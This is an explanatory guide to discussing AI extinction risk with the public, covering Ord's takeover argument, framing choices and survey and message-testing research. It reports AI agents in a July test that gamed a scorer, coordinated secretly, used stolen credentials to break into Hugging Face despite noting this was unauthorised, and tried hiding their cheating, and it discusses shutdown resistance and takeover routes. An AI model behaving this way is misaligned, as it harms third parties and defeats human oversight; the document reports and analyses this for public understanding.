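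Many listeners will object that a chatbot only predicts words. That fairly describes the first stage of its training, but companies then train it on tasks and connect it to software that carries out what it writes. If it writes a command to delete a file and a computer runs it, the file is gone, whether we call the command a prediction or a decision. OpenAI also found that agents cheated in increasingly complex ways during one of the training runs behind its research model, and that the training rewarded this.

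Others ask why a system clever enough to take over the world wouldn't understand that we don't want it to. Ord replies that it would understand. We don't yet know how to make a system that changes its aims when it notices that they conflict with ours. Some of the agents in July wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, but continued the attack anyway.

Informed sceptics have better objections. One expert surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) wrote that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all". Another complained that people wrongly assume the warnings are only about language models. AI systems have become much more capable since that survey, but it is still unclear whether they have lasting aims or only habits that change with the situation. A system trained with rewards will not necessarily try to get as much reward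 as it can, though Ord assumes it will. A child whose parents praise her for tidying her room may come to like order or praise, or may tidy only when someone is watching.

### Step 2: acting without a body

The second step is easier to explain. An AI system with internet access can do much of what a person can do with a laptop and a bank account, including paying people to do physical work.

Ord argues that an AI system could be dangerous without robots. He calls the usual objection, that it would need them, a major misconception that comes from Hollywood and the media. He writes that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan took power by using words to convince millions of people to fight for them. He suggests that an AI system might hide copies of itself on badly protected computers around the world, steal money, and use that money or blackmail to get people to work for it. Apart from the self-copying,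 criminals have already done all of these things.

Ord wrote in 2020 that no existing AI system could do any of this. A speaker who borrows from his chapter would do better to leave that line out, because in July AI agents used stolen credentials to break into another company's computers.

Ord's argument is weakest in explaining how an AI system that people can't get rid of would go on to take control. A criminal gang that the police can't get rid of still doesn't run a country. Ord suggests that the system might develop new weapons or manipulate world leaders, but he concedes that this part of his story is more speculative. His examples of dictators don't help much here, because they spent years building up parties and armies, and many people who wanted that kind of power never got it.

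Some listeners who doubt that an AI system could seize power may find it easier to believe that people would hand power over. A bank might let AI approve loans, and then a government might let it set budgets, each time because AI does the job more cheaply. After a few decades, nobody may know how to do these jobs without it. Ord mentions this gradual handover as a separate risk. One expert in the 2025 survey thought it was a misconception that catastrophe would come from rogue AI, since harms to society could build up slowly instead.

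### Step 3: why more access helps

An everyday task makes the third step clear:

Suppose you ask an AI assistant to book your holiday. It will do a better job if it can use your email, your calendar and your bank card, and it can't book anything if you switch it off halfway through. Much the same is true of almost any task.

People often ask why an AI would want to harm us. It could be dangerous without wanting anything the way people do. Ord argues that a system might resist being switched off, without any fear of death, because it then couldn't finish its task. It would have the same reason to collect money and computing power, whatever the task.

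The July incident fits this reasoning quite well. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Others ended their own runs so that the rest could learn how the scorer worked, as Greenblatt describes. A speaker shouldn't tell people that AI has a survival instinct, because staying switched on mattered to these agents only as long as it helped with the cheating.

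Many people may not know that AI systems can deceive people or act to avoid a shutdown. In a US survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, just under half of adults correctly judged the first ability, and fewer correctly judged the second.

Sceptics can accept that more access would be useful to an AI system but deny that the system will take it. Most office workers don't steal a colleague's password, even when it would help them finish sooner. Some of the agents in July read the message board, called what they saw unethical and refused to join in. OpenAI later found that the tendency to break into its systems during the same kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when it used ChatGPT's ordinary set-up and instructions. Training and instructions can therefore produce restraint, but people still disagree about whether it would last in a far more capable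 system, where a single failure could be catastrophic.

### Step 4: when people can't correct it

Almost everyone's first suggestion is to **unplug it**. A speaker could answer:

You can unplug a machine if you notice the problem in time, know where the machine is and can manage without it. A system that plans better than you do could make sure that at least one of these isn't true.

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took weeks to recognise how serious the problem was. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet, but the staff who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this activity was. Their repairs happened to wipe the board, but the agents built another within days. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests and to investigate.

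Sceptics also have a good reply here, because unplugging did work. The delay had more to do with poor supervision than with the agents' brilliance. Stephen Casper, a public policy professor at Harvard, told Scientific American that the system was apparently neither well isolated nor well monitored. OpenAI believes that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests in July. The agents did try out ways of hiding their cheating, but Greenblatt found that they only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

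Nobody can yet test whether supervision would work on a system that plans much better than its supervisors. Chess can help explain why people worry. In 2017 the program AlphaZero taught itself the game and within hours played better than the best humans or traditional chess programs. A beginner playing it can't say which move will beat him, but he can be fairly sure that he will lose. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because both chess players start with the same pieces, whereas people start out owning the computers and the power stations, and can change the rules.

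### Ways to begin

**Comparing AI with familiar threats** quickly shows people how serious the danger might be. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But it can also start an argument about which threat matters most. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* covers the 31% of respondents in one survey who disagreed. Of these, 36% said that other priorities were more important, and 23% said that AI wouldn't cause extinction. The word "priority" in the statement may have prompted the first objection.

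One online introduction originally opened with the claim that if human civilisation is destroyed this century, the most likely cause is advanced AI. The writers called this a bold claim on a planet that also has climate change, more than ten thousand nuclear weapons and Vladimir Putin. One reader thought the joke made them look naive about geopolitics and would put off people who work in government. They had only meant to acknowledge that other threats seem more concrete to many people, but they removed every mention of those threats. The same reader later said that bringing up Putin works very well with most people, but that such talk can damage a career in Washington. The reader based both claims on personal experience, not a test.

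Comparisons can also help explain one part of the argument, as long as the speaker knows where they stop being accurate. The entries below are based on judgement rather than tests.

| Comparison | What it helps to explain | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | One technology can threaten everyone | A bomb doesn't choose its next step |
| Pandemics | Something can spread and kill without hating anyone | A virus can't plan around a quarantine |
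| Humans and chimpanzees | The cleverer species ends up in control | Chimpanzees didn't build humans or test them first |
| A dog and an open gate | A task can lead somewhere nobody intended | It sounds harmless, and the owner can fetch the dog |
| Chess against AlphaZero | You can expect to lose without knowing how | The sides start equal and the rules are fixed |

A comparison that specialists use will not necessarily help the public. *UK Compass*, a 2026 report on British opinion, warns that persuasion built on policymakers' metaphors never reaches ordinary people. The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how people think about social issues, included metaphors in a round of tests with 8,255 Americans (*Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI*, 2026).

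**Citing experts** may help people who already suspect a danger but are afraid of looking silly, though it is easy to overstate how much experts agree. Ord quotes the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who called the case for existential risk "very much a fringe argument", and answers him with a list of leading researchers who take it seriously. Karanam, who coded most of the answers to a UK survey with nearly 4,000 responses, reports that only 3% of AI researchers were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, compared with 11% for malicious use. The survey asked for people's main concern, so the other 97% didn't necessarily dismiss the threat. It is accurate to say that some leading researchers take the threat seriously, but not that experts agree. Even listeners who trust the experts completely won't learn from this how AI could cause extinction.

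**Starting with misuse** is easier because many people already have it in mind. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, more Americans were worried about people using AI to do harm than about agents acting by themselves. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues for a related approach, beginning with everyday harms to jobs, relationships and mental health. Listeners who hear about misuse first may conclude that keeping AI away from criminals would solve the whole problem. A speaker can address this by telling the same story twice with one change, as with the engineered pandemic. In the first version, a criminal tells an AI system to break into a company. In the second, nobody gives that order, and the system breaks in anyway because doing so might help it pass a test.

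The main advantage of **starting with a recorded incident** is that it has already happened, which answers listeners who ask whether any of this is real. In *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the focus-group firm Engagious recommends talking about current problems first, then the Hugging Face incident, then future catastrophes. But the incident can't support the whole argument, because it ended with people in control.

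The best way to begin with someone who has no background seems to be a short misuse story that leads into the incident. The story starts from something people already believe and then shows them what is different. There isn't much evidence to check this against. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that comparatively little work has examined how audiences respond to structured arguments about AI risk.

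### A worked explanation

Read down the left-hand column for an explanation of about 150 words. The right-hand column gives the step that each sentence carries.

| Sentence | Step |
|---|---|
| Nobody writes a modern AI system line by line. | 1 |
| A company trains it, adjusting it again and again until it scores well at its tasks, and it can pick up habits nobody intended, such as cheating. | 1 |
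| It can then work through the internet, spending money and asking people to do things. | 2 |
| Most jobs go better with more access and stop if someone switches the system off. | 3 |
| So a system could get round our limits without hating us or feeling anything at all. | 3 |
| In July 2026, AI systems trying to cheat on a hacking test broke into another company, though nobody had told them to. | Evidence for 1, 2 and 3 |
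| People stopped them, and the known damage was limited. | Limit of that evidence |
| A system that planned much better than we do might hide what it was doing until it was too late to stop. | 4 |
| People might then lose control of their future for good, or even die out. | What could follow from 4 |
| Experts disagree about how likely that is. | How much is known |

The claim that people could "even die out" needs more support if the listener asks, because, as Ord points out, people could lose control of their future without becoming extinct. The speaker would have to add a reason why the system's plans would lead to extinction. For example, the system might use up land and energy that people need to live, or kill them so that they couldn't interfere.

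As with nuclear winter, a new case is a good way to test understanding. Suppose a hospital tells an AI system to shorten its waiting list. Someone who has followed the steps may suggest that the system could delete names from the list and would have a reason to hide this from the staff. A listener who still pictures a film robot may say that nothing can go wrong unless the system turns against the patients.

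## How do people weigh extinction, and how should its odds be stated?

Someone who understands how a threat could kill everyone still has to judge how much worse that would be than killing nearly everyone. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills them all. Almost anyone would rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between peace and the war with survivors, or between that war and extinction.

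If only deaths matter, a war that kills 99% of people is almost as bad as extinction. In a world of eight billion people, the war kills 7.92 billion, and extinction adds another 80 million. Parfit nevertheless thought the gap between 99% and 100% was larger than the gap between no deaths and 99%, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. He expected most people to disagree.

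### Nearly everyone, or everyone

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of the question to 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the US and 196 Oxford students. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered 99% to 80% to make recovery seem more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference in badness was greater. The researchers counted those who chose the difference between 80% and 100% dying as finding extinction **uniquely bad**.

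Parfit's prediction held up. Only 23% of the British group, 19% of the Americans and 37% of the students found extinction uniquely bad.

The team also gave randomly chosen participants altered versions of the question. One was about zebras, whose extinction would hardly affect people. In another, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. In a third, people still died, but the team briefly reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, explaining that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members but would have no future if everyone died. In the last version, survivors' descendants would have a very long future without war, crime or depression.

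| Version | Found extinction uniquely bad, Britain | Found extinction uniquely bad, US |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% |

Every version raised the share, though the rise for the sterility version in the US fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers conclude that people asked the original question think mainly of the victims and overlook the long term unless reminded of it.

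These percentages leave out anyone who ranked the outcomes in an unexpected order, which more people did after the reminder. Those exclusions don't explain the effect, because the reminder still raises the share from 19% to 39% when every British participant is counted. A more serious problem is that the reminder includes part of the argument for seeing extinction as uniquely bad, so a few participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear. Even with the reminder, about half the British group and most of the Americans didn't find extinction uniquely bad.

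People who work on these risks start with a different view. Of the 28 people who called existential risk their most important cause and answered the original question, 24 found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting. A speaker from this group could easily forget to mention the future because its importance seems obvious to them.

However, people who give the majority answer may not be overlooking anything. Parfit's argument relies on the survivors recovering. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden point out that recovery depends on how many children the survivors choose to have. According to a summary of their work, *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?*, population fails to recover in two of the three standard economic models of fertility. If the population stayed low permanently, a catastrophe with survivors would already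 have deprived humanity of much of its future, and extinction would add less to the loss.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a blog post about the experiments, Schubert (2019) suggests that people's answers are unstable because the question is hard and most people have never thought much about it. A few sentences can change their answers, so a later speaker may be able to reverse the change.

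### Important, but not first

Believing that extinction would be terrible doesn't settle how much effort to spend on preventing it. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) ran five studies in the US and China for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. About two-thirds of participants said extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, and most of the rest said it would be neither good nor bad.

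In one sample of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's "very highest priority". But when 251 other Americans ranked it against seven other goals, it came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. It ranked above only transport and car crashes.

The researchers also asked how likely extinction was and how likely it would have to be to deserve top priority. The median answers were 5% and 30% in the American sample, and 15% and 40% in the Chinese sample. Among the Americans, 71% said extinction would have to be more likely than they thought it was. But 63% had also agreed that it should be the top priority, so at least a third of the sample must have given both answers, which are hard to reconcile.

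Two experiments tried to raise the priority people gave to preventing extinction. In one, 1,000 Americans said how likely human extinction would have to be before preventing it should be the top priority. Half of them first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million. Thinking about the city first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But it barely changed how strongly people preferred preventing extinction to a goal such as health care. On a scale from −3 (strongly prefer the other goal) to +3 (strongly prefer preventing extinction), the average was 0.64 with the city question and 0.54 without it.

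In the other experiment, some participants took a 10-to-15-minute lesson on multiplying the chance of a disaster by its harm. Most of them learned to do it. Their priorities were the same as the other participants', but their median estimate of the chance of extinction was lower (5% compared with 12%).

People's priorities may be less fixed than Coleman and colleagues suggest. The groups that had no lesson and no city question averaged 0.54 in one experiment and −0.68 in the other, a far bigger difference than either intervention made. Everyone in the city experiment had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone on Earth if it happened, which may have made extinction more vivid. The samples were separate, so this is only a guess, but wording and question order might matter more than a lesson in arithmetic.

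### People alive now, or future generations

A warning about extinction can emphasize that you and everyone you know might die, or that future people would never get to live. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein took the first approach in 1955, when they warned that nuclear weapons could bring "universal death", according to The New York Review of Books.

The Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh made both cases in a public lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). The case based on people alive now uses a standard economic tool. Suppose people would each pay $5,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. A thousand of them would together pay $5 million to prevent, on average, one death. By the same reasoning, each should be willing to pay $5,000 to cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 1,000, even if they care only about themselves.

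Leigh cites the economist Charles Jones, who applied this reasoning to AI. Some versions of Jones's model justify spending 1% of a country's income every year on reducing the risk, without giving any weight to future generations. His main version justifies spending over 8%. Both results depend on how likely extinction is and how much the money would help, and nobody can measure either.

The argument from future generations starts with how many people could exist. About 100 billion humans have lived so far, and Leigh thinks trillions more might live. On the **total view**, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the absence of those lives would be a huge loss. On a **person-affecting view**, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist aren't harmed. Leigh finds it hard to believe that extra lives worth living count for nothing. He also objects to discounting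 future lives the way economists often discount future income. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one life today outweighs 8 billion lives 500 years from now, since 1.05⁵⁰⁰ is about 39 billion.

Talking about people alive now requires no agreement about future generations, and it covers disasters that kill billions without ending the species. But it makes extinction compete with health care, which also saves people alive now and which Americans ranked first. Talking about future generations gives a reason to treat extinction differently, but listeners may not share the assumptions behind it. In a preliminary study by Schubert and colleagues, Americans expected the future to be only about as good as the present, and were close to neutral on whether adding a happy person makes the world better. The better they expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction was, so the argument about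 future generations may appeal mostly to optimists.

Many people seem to want humanity to continue, whether or not they care about the total number of lives. A speaker could appeal to that wish without mentioning trillions of people, which may be an easier way to talk about the future. Participants in the studies by Coleman and colleagues rated the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations among the strongest reasons why extinction would be bad, along with the pain of those who die. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a separate study by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, found that people prefer a small population that lasts a very long time to a larger one that ends sooner.

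The long-term reminder comes closest to testing these approaches, but no group read a warning about their own deaths, and the researchers measured which loss seemed worse, not what people wanted done about it. Without a direct comparison, it seems safer to start with people alive now, since almost every listener already cares about them, and then add what else would be lost.

### The car crash comparison

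In April 2016 *The Atlantic* told its readers that extinction was over five times likelier than a car crash to kill a typical person. The claim came from Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report whose authors included Schubert. It started from a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. If so, humanity has a 99.9% chance of surviving any one year, and the chance of extinction within a century is

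1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5%. An American's chance of dying in a car crash is 1 in 9,395 a year, or about 1 in 120 over a lifetime, according to Geier (2016), in *Don’t Worry About Car Crashes*. On these figures, extinction is about nine times as likely to kill someone in a given year.

But the 0.1% was an assumption, not an estimate. It came from the Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on the economics of climate change. The review gave people less weight for living later only because humanity might be extinct by then. It assumed a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, which gives someone living a century from now about 90% of the weight of someone alive today. The number has strange results as a forecast. Humanity would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting another 10,000 years, although people have already been farming for about that long.

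*Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (Sandman, 2016) describes how the assumption came to be reported as a finding. Sandman, a risk communication consultant, wrote it as an email to a journalist whose article never ran. The 2016 report said that the Stern Review "suggested" a 0.1% risk, but a full-page quotation in it called the figure an "estimate", and *The Atlantic* based its article on that quotation. *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely*, a post by HughPickens.com on the technology site Slashdot, then tied the number to two particular causes, climate change and accidental nuclear war. After a critic on Tumblr pointed out the mistake, the report's authors published a correction and got *The Atlantic* to change its article.

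People repeatedly made mistakes with small probabilities. Sandman noticed that *The Atlantic*'s correction gave the assumed risk as ".01", which is ten times too high. Geier converted 1 in 120 into 1.2%, when it is about 0.8%. *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, a forum post written after the correction, recognises that the assumed risk was a modelling assumption but still lists it among the sources for the writer's own estimate of about 10% a century.

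Even with a sound estimate, the comparison would mislead. Road deaths happen every year, and officials count them. Extinction has no yearly death toll, and even at a risk of 0.1% a year, a given century would have about a 90% chance of passing without it. Listeners who check the claim against experience will think of people who died on the road but nobody who died in an extinction, and may decide that the speaker is being silly.

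The term "extinction event" adds to the confusion. Sandman uses "mass extinction event" for anything that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, and counts two in history, both pandemics. Humanity recovered from both, so they were global catastrophes rather than extinctions.

He thinks the report's main point holds despite the mistake. People wear seat belts although they probably won't crash, so it makes sense to prepare for other unlikely disasters too, and that argument doesn't depend on the 0.1% figure.

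### What to say along with a number

The same assumed risk sounds negligible as 0.1% a year and alarming as 9.5% a century, so a speaker should always name the period and could give both figures. The speaker should also say which outcome the figure covers. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh said that Toby Ord puts the chance of extinction this century at 1 in 6, but Ord's figure covers all existential catastrophes, including ones that people survive. In a survey of specialists cited by Coleman and colleagues, the median estimate for extinction alone was 6%.

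How an estimate was made also matters. Humanity's long survival provides some evidence about natural risks. If asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes had a 1-in-1,000 chance of wiping us out each year, our species would have had practically no chance of lasting hundreds of thousands of years. Researchers who reason this way conclude that the natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year. We have no such record for nuclear weapons or AI. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, warns of "deep uncertainty" because extinction would require events that have been very rare or have never happened.

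It also matters whether people are asked when extinction will happen or how likely it is. Coleman and colleagues mention an earlier study in which only 3% of participants expected extinction within 100 years. Yet about three-quarters of their own American participants put the chance of extinction in that period at 1% or more. These results are compatible if people who are asked for a date give only the one they think most likely.

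A short statement of the odds might go like this:

Nobody can measure the chance that humanity will die out this century. When researchers asked 80 specialists to estimate it, the median answer was 6%. That figure is a judgement, with no past cases to check it against. Natural dangers such as asteroids probably account for very little of the risk, because our species has survived them for hundreds of thousands of years.

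### What makes people take precautions

Sandman doubts that even accurate statistics would do much to change how people judge a risk. He separates a risk's **hazard**, the harm it is likely to do, from its **outrage**, the fear or anger it provokes. Suppose one danger kills 50 people a year, scattered across the country, and another has a one-in-ten chance of killing all 5,000 people in one neighbourhood within a decade. The expected number of deaths is 50 a year in both cases, but people are far more likely to find the second danger unacceptable. Sandman believes people mostly think a risk is serious because it upsets them, and much less often the other way round.

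His main examples come from driving. He says people started wearing seat belts mostly to avoid a ticket or to set an example for their children, who had learned at school to make a fuss about them. Campaigners made drunk driving shameful. Statistics about deaths had little to do with either change.

Extinction ought to be upsetting, since it is catastrophic, unfamiliar and memorable. Sandman gives five reasons why people still do little about it. Some find the fear unbearable and deny the danger. Some think that nothing can be done, or that they can't do anything themselves. Few feel personally responsible. People also treat a very small chance as zero. Some dislike the remedy more than the danger, like the Americans in the 1980s who feared Soviet domination more than the arms race.

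The surveys by Coleman and colleagues bear on two of these reasons. In one sample, 92% of Americans thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk. In another study, people rated who could make a meaningful difference on a scale from 1 to 7, and gave governments an average of 5.8 and ordinary citizens 3.0. So most people lack personal **efficacy**, the belief that they can contribute to a response that would work. Rounding down to zero seems less common, since many people put the chance at 1% or more, though they may not take the number they enter in a survey seriously.

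Sandman also describes a **seesaw**. People who are torn between "it's awful" and "it's unlikely" tend to lean towards whichever point the speaker neglects. To worry them, he would say, "Even though it's really awful, look how unlikely it is." But he expects people without an opinion to accept whatever the speaker emphasises. If most people have hardly thought about extinction, as Schubert suggests, stressing how unlikely it is could reassure much of the audience instead.

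Sandman's advice rests on more than 40 years of consulting, much of it spent calming people down for corporate clients, rather than on experiments. The failed lesson in multiplying chance by harm fits his view of statistics, but that study didn't test outrage as an alternative. Outrage can also misdirect money. Sandman himself says dengue was a bigger danger to Americans than Zika, a similar virus, but photographs of babies with birth defects made Zika more upsetting, and the US government proposed spending far more on it.

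Seat-belt laws gave drivers something specific to do and a penalty for not doing it. A voter worried about extinction has no action that simple to take, but a speaker can at least name a decision the government is about to make and explain how to influence it.

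## Which messages about AI risk change what people believe and support?

Most warnings about AI make people rate the danger higher when surveyed a few minutes later. Researchers have less often tested whether a warning also changes which policies people support, and they have rarely checked weeks later whether the effect lasted. One large team did check, after an experiment on AI and jobs, and found that the change in policy preferences had disappeared.

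### Before and after a warning

In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory showed news articles and videos about AI to 500 American and Dutch people. It ran ten surveys of 50 people each, and everyone in a survey saw the same item. Before and after seeing it, participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and estimated the chance that AI would do so. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles. On average, 40% of participants added AI to their list or moved it up, ranging from 26% to 64% across the surveys.

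The 40% figure is probably too high. Someone who has just watched a news item about AI will have AI in mind when asked about threats, whether or not the item was convincing. The researchers also counted everyone who moved AI up without subtracting those who moved it down, so some of the 40% may have changed their answers at random. A second group that answered twice without seeing any news in between would have shown how often people change their answers anyway.

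An even simpler method is to ask people afterwards whether they have changed their minds. Wilson, who wants to inform more of the public about AI risk, did this in a pilot study using a three-minute article on superintelligence. Wilson reports that 52% of readers said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. But people often misremember what they used to think, and some readers may say they are more concerned to be polite.

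Attendees at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 heard a much longer case. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the moderator, Greg Kestin, for about 35, and then took audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Soares and Kestin, compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming nobody outside the AI companies did much to stop them.

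The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change. People had to choose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next.

The audience had also chosen to attend an evening talk on why AI might kill everyone. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll with the same wording. The study had no control group, and some of the audience may have felt they should look persuaded, even in an anonymous survey. It provides decent evidence that a good argument can shift some interested listeners by a few points, but little evidence about how other people would respond.

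Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. In one, the writers suggest that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and were less confident that testing could make AI safe. Their expectations about AI replacing human workers hardly changed. The researchers couldn't tell whether people had become more worried about losing control of AI, which is central to most warnings about extinction.

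Even the fall in confidence in testing is uncertain, because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone. If the later questions tended to get gloomier answers, measured confidence would have fallen whatever people had read. The result for AI's effect on society is more reliable because it used a single question.

### Fearful and hopeful articles

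For a master's dissertation at Oxford, a student who posted the results online as Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different article on AI risk, and a control group read none. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe if people misuse it or it gets out of control. A fearful version covered only the dangers, a hopeful one emphasised promising work to reduce them, and a mixed one started with fear and ended with hope.

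The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Of the people who read the fearful article, 9% rated the existential risk from AI at 7 on a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), compared with 2% of the control group. Readers of the fearful article were also a third as likely as the control group to rate it at 1.

Participants also said whether they would support a federal agency that regulates AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Reading any of the three articles raised support compared with the control group. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three weren't statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show which tone raises support most. An automatic summary posted under the results nonetheless presented the ranking as a finding that hope creates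 more support for regulation.

The fearful article did most to raise support for a six-month pause on some AI development. That makes sense if people see a pause as an emergency measure. A reader who thinks AI is moderately risky might welcome an agency but wouldn't want to pause development.

All of these findings are best treated as provisional. One reader pointed out that the trial used a single article for each tone, so another difference between the articles might explain the results, such as the hopeful one being better written. Johanna also warned that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

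### Fear and efficacy

One of Sandman's reasons why people ignore extinction was the feeling that they can't do anything about it. Psychologists who study **fear appeals**, messages that try to persuade people by frightening them, explain this in more detail. They think a person who hears such a message first judges whether the danger is serious and could affect them. If it isn't, they ignore the message. If it is, they judge whether some response would work and whether they could carry it out, which together make up efficacy. People who see such a response tend to take it. Those who don't can still make themselves feel better by looking away, deciding that the danger is exaggerated, or getting annoyed with the person who mentioned it.

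If a cigarette packet shows a photograph of a diseased lung and gives the number of a service that helps people quit, a smoker might call. But a smoker who has tried to quit six times and thinks he never will may buy a case that hides the photograph.

Most experiments on this theory concern health. Reviews that pool them generally find that frightening messages persuade people on average, and work better when they describe an effective response. Researchers disagree about whether frightening messages without such a response backfire or are just less effective.

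With AI, efficacy is more complicated, because nobody can remove the danger by changing their own habits. A voter has to believe both that a law would work and that her support would help pass it. Johanna's trial measured only the first belief. People who thought regulation would be effective supported it more, which partly explains why support was highest after the hopeful article. However, the trial randomly assigned the articles but not the beliefs, so people who already liked the idea of a regulator may have been readier to say it would work.

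*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) describes a survey with a similar pattern and the same limitation. Respondents who thought AI was risky were more likely to want to slow it down or ban some uses. Support for regulation was higher among those who trusted the government to regulate AI and lower among those who trusted companies to develop it safely.

The trial gives the theory only partial support. The mixed article came closest to what the theory recommends, a threat followed by a remedy, but support for regulation was not significantly higher after it than after the other two. Readers of the fearful article, which offered no remedy, said they were more likely than the control group to look for further information and to talk about the risks in the next six months, whereas the theory predicts that they would be inclined to avoid the subject. The effect was small, and readers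 may not have done what they said they would. Consistent with the theory, readers found the fearful article less credible.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* is more pessimistic, arguing that most of the public will dismiss a warning that AI could kill everyone because reminders of death make people defensive. The paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. In the experiments above, people who read about extinction by AI rated it more likely on average, which counts against a simple version of the claim. But they may have stopped thinking about it by the next day.

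### Jobs, children and extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* recommends beginning with everyday harms, based partly on a message test with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The researchers wrote 18 short messages, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant saw 15 random sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did very well, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

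This method, called **maximum difference scaling**, is good at ranking messages because people can't praise them all. But it can't show whether any of the messages works, because people have to choose the most and least compelling message in every set, even if they find all of them persuasive or none of them. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 could give exactly the same answers as someone who would never sign anything.

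The researchers didn't include a comparison group that saw no messages, or measure what people believed before and after. A low score for existential risk could therefore mean that these messages put people off, had no effect, or worked well but not as well as messages about jobs.

Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages about a theme. The average for mental health was low largely because of one message, about an AI that was a good therapist until it made someone doubt what was real. Without that message, people chose the theme as best and worst about equally often. A clumsy sentence about extinction could have lowered the average for existential risk in the same way. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, so the thought of mass death alone probably doesn't put people off.

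Existential risk ranked last or second to last out of six themes for most groups, and fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The abstract's claim that it was the worst theme "across all demographics" is therefore too strong.

The ranking does fit the poll by The Argument, in which voters who expected AI to cause extinction rarely named it as a top issue. So people may well find extinction less motivating than jobs. But the researchers go further and advise campaigners to mobilise people over jobs and children. They expect this to lead to rules, such as safety testing and independent audits, that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, though they concede that it might lead only to something like parental controls on chatbots.

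A much larger experiment raises doubts about whether warnings about jobs mobilise people. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Randomly chosen groups read a pessimistic, optimistic or balanced statement from a fictional politician about what AI and automation would do to the economy, while a control group read no statement. In the pessimistic version, the politician warned of fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.

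| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene, compared with the control group | Willing to sign a petition, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3 points |

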